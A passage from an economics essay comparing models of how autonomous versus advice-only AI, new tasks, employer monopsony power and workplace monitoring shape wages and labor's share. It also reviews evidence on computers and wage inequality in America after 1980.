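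The next table applies their formulas with h at 0.5, people's knowledge spread evenly between 0 and 1, and AI knowledge at the two levels that Ide and Talamàs plot. Without AI, someone with knowledge 0.425 would be a worker and someone with 0.85 would be a solver. "Labor income" is the average pay of everyone in the economy.

| | Pay of least knowledgeable person | Pay of most knowledgeable person | Ratio | Labor income |
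|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 4.4 | 0.69 |
| Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.425 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 7.5 | 0.76 |
| Advice-only AI, knowledge 0.425 | 0.43 | 1.56 | 3.7 | 0.70 |
| Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.85 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 4.7 | 0.71 |
| Advice-only AI, knowledge 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 0.87 |

An autonomous AI agent with knowledge 0.85 can solve 85 percent of problems by itself. The model assumes more computing power than people can use, so some agents work alone and produce 0.85 each. Their owners won't rent them out for less, so each agent's price is 0.85. The most knowledgeable person can solve any problem and can support 13.3 agents, because each needs help with only 15 percent of its problems. The team produces 13.3 units and the agents cost 11.3, so the expert keeps 2. Without AI, the expert would support 8.5 people and earn 1.58. This resembles a superstar effect, since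 the expert's knowledge now applies to more problems.

Experts can gain even if their teams shrink. An expert can support only 3.5 agents whose knowledge is 0.425, but each costs about half as much as one of the human workers the expert used to supervise, and the expert again earns 2.

The effect on people at the bottom depends on how much the AI knows. A person with no knowledge asks for help with every problem, and each question takes half of an agent's time. An AI solver with knowledge 0.85 costs that person about 0.43 and leaves them about 0.43, slightly more than the 0.36 they earned with a human solver. But AI with knowledge 0.425 is more useful to firms as a rival worker than as a solver. The best human solvers switch to supervising AI agents, and the least knowledgeable people, left with worse help, earn only 0.27. Ide and Talamàs cite what they call anecdotal evidence that junior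 analysts at investment banks have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over work that juniors used to do.

Autonomous AI always reduces the pay of people whose knowledge it exactly matches. Someone with knowledge 0.85 would earn about 1.00 without AI and 0.85 with it. The people who gain are at the extremes, so comparing only the top and the bottom would miss those who lose most.

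If AI can only advise, an agent produces nothing unless it is helping someone. Spare computing power lies idle, and competition pushes its price to zero. A person with no knowledge can then use an AI solver for free and keep the whole 0.85. Experts do worse, because they have no AI agents to supervise and can't hire human workers for less than the 0.85 those workers could earn with free advice.

Output is also lower with advice-only AI, for the same reason. Suppose the economy has enough computing power for three agents per person. With autonomous AI at 0.85, output per person is 3.26, of which people earn 0.71 as pay and the owners of computing power receive 2.55. With advice-only AI, output per person is 0.87, and people earn all of it. Autonomy therefore raises output by less than the amount the owners receive, and pay falls. Ide and Talamàs describe a trade-off between output and inequality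 in labor income, but this example also shows a trade-off between output and labor's share.

Workers as a group can earn more when AI works autonomously than when it only advises. With AI knowledge at 0.425, they earn 0.76 on average if it is autonomous and 0.70 if it is not. Preventing weak AI from working alone would raise the lowest pay but reduce workers' total pay.

### Computing power, competition and bargaining

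These results depend heavily on how much computing power there is. Ide and Talamàs assume it is abundant compared with people's time but scarce compared with the work available. This keeps everyone employed, since there is always another problem for someone to try. If computing power exceeds the available work, autonomous AI puts everyone less knowledgeable than itself out of a job. More knowledgeable people keep their jobs because they can still solve problems the AI can't, but they lose this advantage if AI can solve every problem.

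The model also assumes competitive markets, in which every firm can rent the same AI at the same price and no firm makes a profit. Ide and Talamàs defend this assumption by arguing that customers move quickly to the best AI system, so competition wears down any provider's advantage. They may be right, but the zero price for advice-only AI depends on that competition. If one company controlled the only good AI adviser, it could charge for it and take much of the increase from 0.36 to 0.85.

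The model also leaves out bargaining. Employers can see exactly how much everyone knows and pay them exactly what they add to output. With advice-only AI at 0.85, about 73 percent of people earn the same 0.85, because what they produce depends on the AI's knowledge, not their own. In a competitive market, this is very good for those at the bottom. But it also makes these people interchangeable, so in a town with few other jobs, an employer would have more power over each of them, as with the airline's technicians.

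Governments that want to limit AI to giving advice would need to coordinate internationally, according to *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamas, 2025). The paper extends the analysis to two regions and finds that banning autonomous AI in the emerging economy alone does little for that economy's lower-skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable people.

A further assumption is that knowledge has only one dimension, so whoever knows more can solve every problem that others can. Real AI systems are much better than people at some things and worse at others. In *The Turing Valley* (2024, revised July 2026), Ide and Talamàs allow for this and find that wages can rise when AI improves at the things people do better.

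Suppose AI tries 100 problems and solves 50. It passes the other 50 to people, who solve 20. People's time is the bottleneck, so their wage equals their success rate, 20/50 or 0.40. The AI then improves and solves 5 of the problems people used to solve, along with 15 that nobody could. It now passes on only 30, of which people solve 15, and the wage rises to 0.50 because people spend less of their time on problems they can't solve. The wage can rise this way only if people and AI are bad at combining partial solutions. If they combine their knowledge perfectly, every problem the AI newly takes over is one that people were helping to solve, and the wage falls.

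This is a counterexample to the idea that AI which imitates people more closely must lower their wages. It is less reassuring about power, because employers need people less after the improvement even though the wage has risen by a quarter. Before the improvement, these teams would lose 29 percent of their output if the people walked out (20 of 70 solved problems). Afterwards, they would lose 18 percent (15 of 85).

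### Where the two arguments agree and differ

Agrawal and colleagues agree with Ide and Talamàs that AI's effect on a person's pay depends on whether it competes with that person or with the people they depend on. AI that takes over an expert's work helps people who needed the expert, and AI that takes over routine work helps experts who needed assistants. In both models, AI can raise workers' total pay while some workers earn less. AI's owners also have little or no power over its price in both models, although Agrawal and colleagues name this as an open question.

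Agrawal and colleagues think an engineer's choice between automating and augmenting may be irrelevant to inequality, and they recommend building machines that supply the skills behind very high incomes. Ide and Talamàs, by contrast, think one design choice matters a great deal, because the same knowledge leads to very different pay depending on whether the AI can act alone.

Much of this disagreement comes from an assumption about the easy task. In The Turing Transformation, AI does the hard task and a person always has to do the easy one. The AI therefore resembles Ide and Talamàs's advice-only agents, and both models predict gains for the less skilled. But Agrawal and colleagues have no equivalent of an agent that does the whole job. Satellite maps opened taxi work to people who didn't know the streets because someone still had to drive, but self-driving cars would take that work away from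 them.

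## The case that new tasks and employer power matter more than either

Satellite maps and self-driving cars both change who performs a task that already exists. Some economists think it matters more whether a technology creates new kinds of work, because that work gives people expertise that employers need and can't easily find. Others think employers' power over pay largely determines who gains from any technology. If either group is right, we can't predict much about where power will end up from whether a tool augments or automates work.

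### Five kinds of technology

In their paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues divide technologies into five types by how each changes the tasks people perform. All five tend to raise output per hour, but they affect workers differently.

| Type | Example | Pay | Value of expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Up or down | About the same |
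| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Up or down | About the same |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Up or down overall, often down for installers | Down | Down |
| Expertise-leveling | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down |
| New task-creating | Fiber-optic networks | Up | Up | Up |

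A better cable stripper can lower electricians' pay because the price of their work may fall faster than their output rises. Labor's share of income hardly changes, because people and machines keep the tasks they had. The growth-theory result described earlier concerns a different case, in which a technology makes all labor more efficient at once.

A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician check the oxygen level in a patient's blood alone. Otherwise, somebody has to draw blood, a laboratory technician has to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse has to interpret the result. The device makes the medical technician more valuable, but it makes the others' skills less scarce unless they can move on to harder work.

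Fiber-optic networks created demand for planning, installation and maintenance skills that were scarce because they were new, and few electricians had them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only this type of technology, which creates new tasks, "unambiguously pro-worker", because it makes some workers' skills more valuable without making anyone else's less so. Data science is another example. The job title dates from 2008, and by 2024 about 246,000 Americans worked as data scientists, with median pay of $113,000.

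New jobs don't have this effect if almost anyone can do them. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Some of these occupations were new, but the skills were common or quick to learn, so the pay was low. Acemoglu and colleagues call this more work rather than new work.

They also imagine a third AI tool, "AMT Liftoff", which teaches aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft, first in simulations and then on the job. It creates no competition for existing spacecraft technicians, because there are hardly any. The other two tools have more mixed effects. Even the one that directs untrained recruits helps some people, because it opens the job to workers who would otherwise earn less elsewhere. The one that assists trained technicians creates some new work, because it lets them attempt repairs that were previously impossible.

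New tasks could explain why two centuries of automation haven't pushed the labor share toward zero. In the early nineteenth century, British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds as factories replaced their skills with work that children could do. Wages later recovered as railways, new manufacturing industries and offices created more skilled jobs. Rich countries also automate more than poor ones, yet the labor share in 2020 was 60.5 percent in Northern America and 43.4 percent in Northern Africa. Heavy automation is therefore compatible with a high labor share, but the comparison can't show that new tasks made the difference, because rich and poor countries differ in many other ways.

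### When automation raises pay

Automation can raise pay even without new tasks, if it removes the parts of a job that require the least expertise. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare how computers changed the work of two kinds of clerk after 1980. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping, which left them with problems that required more specialized knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and much of their remaining work was counting, weighing and stocking shelves.

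| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson's explanation is that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines don't do. Automating the easy tasks leaves fewer qualified people, which raises pay, and automating the hard tasks does the opposite. Models based only on how many tasks a machine can do would predict much the same outcome for both kinds of clerk.

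To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from the 1970s with those from 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They rated each task's expertise by its vocabulary, assuming that a rare word from an identifiable field, such as plumbing or ornithology, indicates specialized knowledge. Across 303 occupations, a rise in the expertise required predicted higher pay and lower employment relative to other occupations, and a fall predicted the reverse. Separately, occupations that gained tasks tended to grow in both pay and employment, which supports the emphasis on new tasks.

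This is fairly good evidence that the type of task matters, although vocabulary is a crude measure of expertise. The reason accounting clerks' employment fell is less certain. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that customers may not have wanted much more accounting once it became cheaper. In that case, some qualified clerks were competing for a shrinking number of jobs, and those who remained may have had less bargaining power than their pay suggests.

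If the expertise explanation is right, automation can concentrate bargaining power among workers as well as among owners. The remaining accounting clerks became harder to replace, but there were half a million fewer of them. Inventory clerks became easier to replace individually. Yet if hours per person stayed the same, inventory clerks' total pay rose to about 2.4 times its 1980 level, while accounting clerks' total pay fell by about 5 percent.

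### Why firms may prefer automation

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that most effort is going into automation, even though we might expect companies to create new tasks without encouragement if those tasks are so valuable. They base this on anecdotes and admit that no authoritative estimates exist, so the shortage of pro-worker AI is plausible but unproven. They also think AI is better suited to advising people than to replacing them, because an adviser can be useful while making mistakes and an autonomous system usually has to be nearly flawless. That argument weakens as AI agents become more reliable.

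They offer several reasons why a shortage might exist. Managers in conflict with a union may prefer tools that make its members less essential, and even without a union, firms can gain by automating jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. AI developers have built their businesses around selling automation software, and start-ups that hope to sell to them or be bought by them have reason to build the same kind of product. Many AI researchers also see a machine that can do everything people do as the field's highest goal.

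Taxes are the most measurable reason. Sara Brown, summarizing work by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo for MIT's business school, reports that the average tax rate on American labor has been about 25 percent for decades, while the average rate on equipment, software and buildings fell to about 5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. Suppose a person can do a task for $100 and a machine can do it for $110. If we treat each tax as a surcharge, the person costs the firm $125 and the machine costs $115.50. The firm saves $9.50 by automating, even though the machine uses $10 more of the economy's resources.

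In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best possible taxes on capital and labor would raise employment by 4.02 percent and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. The employment gain is substantial, but the gain in labor's share is less than a sixth of the five-point fall in the earlier automation example, so tax reform alone would probably do little to shift power from owners back to workers.

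The tax advantage for equipment has since grown. It comes partly from bonus depreciation, a rule that lets a company deduct much of a machine's cost immediately instead of over the machine's useful life. The immediate deduction had fallen to 40 percent of the cost of equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) describes how that year's tax law restored it to 100 percent.

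Critics dispute how much harm this does. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the case against machines such as self-checkouts leaves out the useful work cashiers can do once they are free of the checkout. The strength of that objection depends on how soon they find other work, and at what pay. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, warns that tax rates near 100 percent would drive AI development abroad. That warning applies to extreme taxes on AI, but not to taxing capital and labor at similar rates.

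More fundamentally, the tax code doesn't distinguish between the five types of technology. A hospital gets the same deduction for software that helps nurses diagnose patients as a warehouse gets for robots. Taxing labor less would still give some advantage to tools that need people to use them, without requiring officials to judge each tool.

### Steering technology toward new tasks

Acemoglu and colleagues make nine policy proposals, including more equal taxes on capital and labor. They start with health care and education because governments already pay for so much of both. Public insurance covered $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending. Medicare could, for example, pay for more care by nurse practitioners who use AI. Congress has influenced hospitals this way before. About 10 percent of American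 hospitals had electronic health records when it introduced incentives and penalties in 2009, and nearly all had them within a decade.

Nurses would also need legal permission to do more, so Acemoglu and colleagues want to loosen licensing rules. They would fund research into how people and AI can work together, because some combinations perform worse than the person or the AI alone. They also favor competitive prizes for developers, more AI expertise in government, and antitrust action to give start-ups customers other than the largest AI companies. Finally, they would give workers a say in how employers use AI and protect creators and employees whose expertise trains it.

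Officials would have to know which tools deserve support, and Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, doubts in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that anyone can know this in advance. He also sees a paradox in how Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technology, which is as technology that makes expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, and expanding what workers can do usually makes it less scarce.

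Gans points out that education has the same effect. Suppose ten scribes earn 100 each and ninety laborers earn 20 each. If everyone learns to read and pay settles at 40, total pay rises from 2,800 to 4,000, but each scribe loses 60. Mass literacy is therefore an expertise-leveling technology and fails the "unambiguous" test, yet few people would call it bad for workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues claim only that some workers lose from leveling tools, not that the tools are bad. But the example suggests that their test is a poor guide to what governments should support. A tool can also pass the test only temporarily. As they acknowledge, the first people to learn spacecraft maintenance from AMT Liftoff would soon be incumbents, and would have reason to dislike a better version that trained their competitors faster.

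Their real examples also support Gans's doubt about prediction. Electricians and engineers at Schneider Electric use an AI assistant that reportedly halved the time they need to write maintenance reports, but nobody has data on how it affected their pay. The American patent office has a tool that finds earlier inventions similar to the one in an application. The tool creates new tasks if examiners use it to make comparisons that were impossible before, but it only saves labor if they do the same searches faster. In both cases, the type of technology depends on how people use it after the employer buys it.

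The phone app Empowerment Companion gives cleaners advice on their tasks and checks that they have finished them. Amazon's Flex app hires delivery drivers, monitors them and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps use much the same technology and differ because the employers want different things. They also say they can't tell whether employers will eventually decide that using Empowerment Companion like Flex would be more profitable.

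Governments can still support good uses without predicting the effects of every invention. Paying for care by nurse practitioners, for example, rewards hospitals that give nurses more to do, whichever software they choose. But if an employer can use the same app first to help cleaners and then to control them, the employer's power may matter more than the type of technology.

### Employers' power over pay

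Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that typical American workers lost bargaining power because unions declined, the federal minimum wage lost value and policymakers allowed unemployment to stay high. They see technology by itself as largely neutral, but argue that employers who already have too much power can use it to take a larger share of what workers produce.

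The theory of monopsony traces that power to the difficulty of changing jobs, which takes time and can mean a longer commute, new child care and different health insurance. An employer who pays slightly less than others will therefore lose some workers, but not all of them. Monopsony means a single buyer, but an employer can have this power even where workers have several employers to choose from.

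Let ε measure how readily workers come and go. If a firm raises pay by 1 percent, it can employ ε percent more people. It usually has to give the raise to its existing workers too, so hiring one more person costs w × (1 + 1/ε), where w is the wage. A profit-seeking firm keeps hiring until this cost equals MRP, the value of the extra worker's output. Pay is therefore

w = MRP × ε/(1 + ε).

The table shows the result for workers who produce 100 and 120.

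| ε | Pay if the worker produces 100 | Pay if the worker produces 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 109 |
| 4 | 80 | 96 |
| 2 | 67 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 |

With ε at 4, a worker who produces 100 earns 80. Suppose an AI tool raises output to 120, but the worker's skill becomes specific to one company's system, so leaving is harder and ε falls to 2. The worker still earns 80, and the employer keeps 40 instead of 20. With the same gain in output, the worker would earn 96 if every employer used the same system and ε stayed at 4, or 109 if experience with the system made workers so attractive to other firms that ε rose to 10.

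Employers seem to have a good deal of this power. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) reviews the research and finds that most estimates of ε are between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. At the median, the formula puts pay a third below the value of output, but Caldwell and colleagues warn against reading pay directly from ε. An employer may pay more than the formula implies to encourage effort, because workers expect fair treatment, or because the law requires it. If ε is 4 and output is worth 100, for example, the formula puts pay at 80. A minimum wage of 95 would raise pay by 15 and still leave the firm a profit on each worker. The employer would still have monopsony power, but couldn't use it to pay less than 95.

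*Employer Concentration and Outside Options* (Schubert, Stansbury and Taska, 2021) finds that wages also respond meaningfully to changes in the value of jobs outside a worker's occupation. This suggests that an AI tool that teaches widely useful skills could raise pay even for people who never leave. It also supports the idea that offers from other employers affect wages much more than unemployment benefits did in Austria.

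### Cheap monitoring and the same black box

Technology can also lower wages by making workers easier to watch. Bivens and Zipperer draw on an argument by the economist Samuel Bowles that firms get effort from workers either by monitoring them or by paying enough that they fear losing the job. In a simple version, a worker who slacks saves effort worth e but is caught with probability q, and then loses the job and falls back on other pay of o. The lowest wage that prevents slacking is o + e/q.

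If o is 40, e is 5 and the firm catches a quarter of slackers, it has to pay 60. If cameras let it catch half, it has to pay only 50. If the cameras cost 4 per worker, the firm gains 6 and the worker loses 10, a combined loss of 4 with no change in output. A profit-seeking firm would still install them, even though they neither augment nor automate the worker's job. Acemoglu and colleagues treat this kind of surveillance as more harmful than automation. They describe Teleperformance, a call center company in Colombia, which has used AI to analyze video from employees' homes and send managers screenshots of workers who were eating or looking at their phones.

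Bivens and Zipperer's main example is the black box in long-haul trucks. Companies first installed these devices to check that drivers took the rest that safety rules required. The boxes now also help companies avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving cargo. The same device could prove that a driver had waited hours at a port and should be paid for it. Bivens and Zipperer think drivers don't get that pay because deregulation and the decline of their union left them too weak to insist on it. They expect that if the black box had appeared in the 1950s, the union would have kept it out of the trucks.

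They also point to the late 1990s, when low unemployment brought healthy wage growth to most workers even as the internet spread and productivity grew quickly. Rapid technological change therefore doesn't have to hold wages down. But the internet also created many new tasks, so the episode doesn't show that bargaining power matters more than new tasks.

Bivens and Zipperer therefore want governments to keep unemployment low, make it easier to form unions and improve social insurance, while leaving most rules about AI to negotiations in each workplace. They fear that policies aimed at a particular technology will miss the underlying problem. In the mid-2010s, for example, hiring software often rejected people who had been out of work for more than six months. Banning that practice would have helped some of them find work, but other people would have stayed unemployed instead, because there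 were too few jobs.

### How technology changes who can leave

Technology may be less neutral than Bivens and Zipperer suggest. In the monitoring example, cameras lower pay without any change in the law or union membership. A union might have prevented this, but the cameras still gave the employer a power it didn't have before. In the monopsony example, the AI system itself makes it harder for the worker to leave.

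Some evidence suggests that AI is already making workers less likely to leave. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations in American office-based industries before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It measures each occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that large language models could do or speed up. Going from the 10th percentile of exposure to the 90th is associated with a fall of 2.8 percentage points in the share of workers who move directly to another job each year, or 29 percent of the earlier average. Workers' decisions to leave also became less sensitive to pay in the most exposed occupations, while that sensitivity changed little in the least exposed. An employer can therefore pay workers in exposed occupations less than its rivals do and lose fewer of them than before.

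Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same firm and account for remote work, which makes some other explanations less likely. But they measure exposure by what AI could do, not by how firms actually used it. Their measure also combines tasks AI could take over with tasks it could only speed up, so we can't tell from the results whether augmentation or automation weakened workers' position.

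Azar and colleagues find no detectable change in employment in the exposed occupations and no increase in workers leaving for lasting unemployment or inactivity. If their interpretation is right, workers can lose outside options without a rise in unemployment, so low unemployment is not enough to protect them. Unions and minimum wages would still help, because they can raise pay even when workers have few other offers.

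The cost of using a machine instead limits how much they can help, and that limit falls as AI becomes cheaper. In the earlier example, the worker produces 100 and earns 67 because ε is 2. If a machine could produce the same for 80, the employer would still keep the worker, because it makes 33 from the worker and would make only 20 from the machine. A union could raise the worker's pay to almost 80, but above that the machine would be more profitable and the job would be at risk.

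Balmaceda (2025), in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*, finds a similar pattern in a model where firms compete for workers who have personal preferences among employers. Firms with more power over workers automate less, but still more than is efficient. In American data, when job openings are one standard deviation more concentrated among a few employers, the probability of having a firm that installs robots is 5 to 7.5 percentage points lower. The evidence from other countries is weaker because the relationship is no longer statistically clear once Balmaceda accounts for national income. Employer power may thus slow automation while keeping pay low. In Balmaceda's model, a tax on automation would reduce displacement but lower the wages of workers who keep their jobs.

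Employer power also affects how much workers gain from new tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues name only four companies as examples of spaceflight employers, and a technician trained to maintain spacecraft might have few other places to use that skill. Suppose an aircraft technician produces 100 at an airline, with ε at 4, and would produce 130 at a space company, with ε at 2. The technician's pay would rise from 80 to 87, but the amount the employer keeps would more than double, from 20 to 43. If more companies entered the industry and ε rose to 4, the same technician would earn 104.

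## What computers did to wages and the labor share after 1980

The arguments so far rest largely on models and made-up numbers, but economists can check many of them against what happened as computers spread. Between 1980 and 2016 American employers bought computers for almost every kind of work, and pay became much more unequal. Economists at first attributed this mainly to a kind of augmentation, in which computers made graduates more valuable. Later studies attributed more of it to computers replacing workers.

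### Graduates and the skill premium

In 1979, American college graduates in their first five years of work earned 1.44 times as much as high school graduates with the same experience. By 1987 they earned 1.82 times as much. Skill-biased technical change is the idea that new technology caused such increases by raising demand for skilled workers relative to everyone else. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, used survey data on about 1.4 million workers to see how well supply and demand could explain the changes. We can write their equation for the skill premium as

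ln(w_G/w_H) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × ln(E_G/E_H) − (1/σ) × ln(G/H) + constant.

Here w_G and w_H are the wages of college and high school graduates, E_G and E_H are their efficiencies, and G and H are the amounts of work they supply. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers replace one group with the other.

Katz and Murphy estimated σ at about 1.4. At that value, doubling the relative efficiency of college graduates multiplies their relative wage by 2^(0.4/1.4), or 1.22. College graduates who earned 1.5 times as much as high school graduates would then earn 1.83 times as much. Doubling their relative numbers instead reduces their relative wage by 39 percent. Efficiency raises the premium only because σ is above one. If σ were below one, the price of graduates' output would fall faster than the output grew, as with the carpenters who had better hammers, and their relative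 wage would fall.

Nobody can observe relative efficiency directly, so Katz and Murphy assumed that demand for graduates grew at a steady rate. They estimated that this trend raised graduates' relative wage by about 3.3 percent a year, while each 1 percent increase in their relative supply lowered it by about 0.7 percent. Supply grew by 4.5 percent a year on average, almost enough to offset the trend. It grew faster in the 1970s, when the premium fell, and more slowly in the 1980s, when the premium rose. Goldin and Katz (2012) apply the same reasoning to a longer period and argue that demand for educated workers has been rising for at least a century. Pay differences narrowed for much of the twentieth century because the supply of skills grew even faster.

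This explains the timing of the premium fairly well, but it is weak evidence about computers because the equation doesn't include them. Anything that steadily raised demand for graduates would produce the same trend. Katz and Murphy were also wary of estimating σ from only 25 years of data. If σ were 4, the same wages and numbers of workers would imply that demand for graduates grew more slowly in the 1970s and much faster in the 1980s. They found little sign of this acceleration in the movement of jobs between industries and occupations, although they thought their measure understated the growth of demand in the 1980s.

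Efficiency alone is also an implausible explanation for the whole trend, because the equation would require college graduates' efficiency to grow about 11 percent a year faster than high school graduates', doubling the ratio between them roughly every six years. And if computers had only made college graduates more efficient, high school graduates' wages should have risen too, because in this model each group's work makes the other's more valuable. Instead, the real wages of young men with only a high school diploma fell by about 18 percent between 1979 and 1987, so something must have reduced demand for their work.

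### Computers and routine tasks

One possible explanation is that computers took over some of that work. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, as in bookkeeping or installing windshields on an assembly line. Computers substitute for people in routine tasks but complement them in nonroutine tasks that involve solving problems or complex communication. For example, a searchable database helps a lawyer do better research, but computers in 2003 could not argue a case in court.

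Their model has a simple production function:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β.

Q is output, R is routine work by people, C is routine work by computers, and N is nonroutine work. The sum R + C means that people and computers are interchangeable in routine tasks, so nobody can earn more for a unit of routine work than it costs to have a computer do it. If β is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, pay for a unit of routine work also halves. Firms then use so much more routine input that pay for a unit of nonroutine work doubles.

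How a worker fares depends on what else they can do. For example, a bookkeeper might earn 50 but be able to earn only 10 in nonroutine work. After the price falls, the bookkeeper can earn 25 by staying or 20 by switching, so they stay and lose half their pay. A colleague who also earned 50 but could have earned 30 in nonroutine work can now earn 60 there, and gains 10 by switching. Computers also lower labor's share of income, because a growing part of what firms spend on routine tasks goes to them.

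To test the theory, Autor and his coauthors combined government descriptions of each occupation's tasks with data on who worked in it from 1960 to 1998. Starting in the 1970s, Americans did less routine work and more nonroutine analysis and communication. The shift was greatest in industries that adopted computers quickly. In those industries, it was small in the 1960s, before computers were common, and accelerated in each later decade. The shift also occurred among workers with the same education and within individual occupations, so the growing number of graduates can't be the main explanation.

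Autor and colleagues calculate that these changes in tasks explain 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. That number is less certain than the direction of the effect. In an earlier version of the paper, they put it at 30 to 40 percent. For both estimates, they had to convert changes in tasks into demand for education, then compare the result with a growth in demand that economists have to infer from wages. They also compare industries that chose to buy computers with industries that didn't, and these industries may have differed in other ways.

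Still, the routine-task account fits the facts better than a general increase in graduates' efficiency does. It also makes it harder to classify computers as either automating or augmenting work, because an office computer automated the bookkeeper's calculations and augmented the manager who used the results. The graduate wage premium rose for both reasons, so its rise alone doesn't show whether automation or augmentation contributed more to inequality.

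### The problem of timing

David Card and John DiNardo objected in 2002 that inequality rose at the wrong time for computers to be the main cause. The overall spread of American wages grew fastest in the early 1980s, when personal computers were new and few people used one at work. It grew much less in the 1990s, even though computers became far more powerful and most offices connected to the internet. Card and DiNardo also noted that skill-biased change doesn't readily explain why women's pay gained on men's, or why the college premium rose so much more for younger workers than for older ones.

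Supporters of the computer explanation can answer part of this. Katz and Murphy showed that steady growth in demand can make the premium rise and fall if the supply of graduates grows unevenly. But the premium is only one measure of inequality. Katz and Murphy also found that pay differences among people of the same sex, education and experience had been growing since the early 1970s, including years when the premium was falling. They concluded that the growth in these differences and the rise in the premium were at least partly separate, so the number of graduates can't explain both.

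Card and DiNardo's objection is therefore strong against the claim that computers alone drove inequality. Other causes fit the rise in inequality in the early 1980s better, such as the federal minimum wage, which Congress left at $3.35 from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose. The objection is weaker against the claim that computers hurt particular groups of workers over several decades. Testing that claim requires knowing which groups did the work that machines took over.

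### Which workers lost tasks to machines

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to falling relative pay among groups whose routine work was automated. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, then estimated the share of tasks each group had lost to machines.

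The estimate of a group's task losses combines three numbers. Suppose 40 percent of a group works in an industry where automation has cut labor's share of income by 20 percent, and the rest work where nothing has been automated. If people in the group are 1.5 times as likely as others in the industry to hold routine jobs, the group has lost about 12 percent of its tasks (0.40 × 1.5 × 20), before some technical corrections. Between 1980 and 2016, people with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 percent.

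Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, repeat the comparison with a slightly different measure. If one group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its pay fell by about 24 percent relative to the other's. This measure accounts for 66 percent of the differences in wage growth among the 500 groups. When they also allow for education, sex and the growth or decline of industries, the relative fall in pay is still about 20 percent. People with the same level of education thus fared differently depending on how much of their work machines took over, which is hard to explain if computers simply favored graduates.

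The method makes two strong assumptions, that firms automated only routine tasks and that every group doing routine work in an industry lost it at the same rate. If a factory replaced its welders and kept its inspectors, the estimates would treat both groups as equally displaced. Acemoglu and Restrepo also predict how much automation reduced each industry's labor share from its use of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery, rather than observing the reduction directly. An industry that bought robots may also have faced a weakening union or more imports. In the 2022 paper they test for several such causes and conclude that falling union membership and rising markups played only a small part. That is evidence against Bivens and Zipperer's view that technology was largely neutral, though a union's decline may have made it easier for firms to bring in robots.

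The three measures of automation account for about half of the differences among industries in how much the labor share changed after 1987. This doesn't mean that automation caused half of the fall in the national labor share, because other developments may have lowered it in every industry at once. Economists also disagree about how much of the fall to attribute to the growth of a few large firms.

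Inequality also rose before the labor share fell. In official figures for American business, the labor share stayed a little above 60 percent until about 2000 and dropped below 60 percent over the following decade. The main shift in the 1980s was therefore between groups of workers. The larger shift from workers to owners came later, so the rise of the skill premium doesn't show that owners were already taking a larger share.

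### Automating the jobs that pay too well

In the account so far, machines reduce pay by reducing demand for people's work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) add that firms have a special reason to automate jobs that pay rents, meaning the part of pay above what the same workers could earn elsewhere. Extra pay for danger or a scarce skill doesn't count as a rent.

Suppose a worker earns 30 but could earn only 20 in another job, and a machine can do the work for 25. The firm installs the machine and saves 5, while the worker moves to the other job and loses 10. Together they are worse off by 5, because the machine costs 25 and the worker's time is worth only 20 elsewhere. If the original job had paid 20, the firm would have kept the worker. The next table shows the results for different machine costs.

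| Cost of the machine | Firm saves | Worker loses | Combined gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 25 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 18 | 10 | +8 |

Firms will buy any machine that costs less than 30, but only those that cost less than 20 make the economy better off. As with so-so automation, the worst machines are those barely cheaper than people. But so-so automation still brings small gains, while automation that removes rents can reduce total output.

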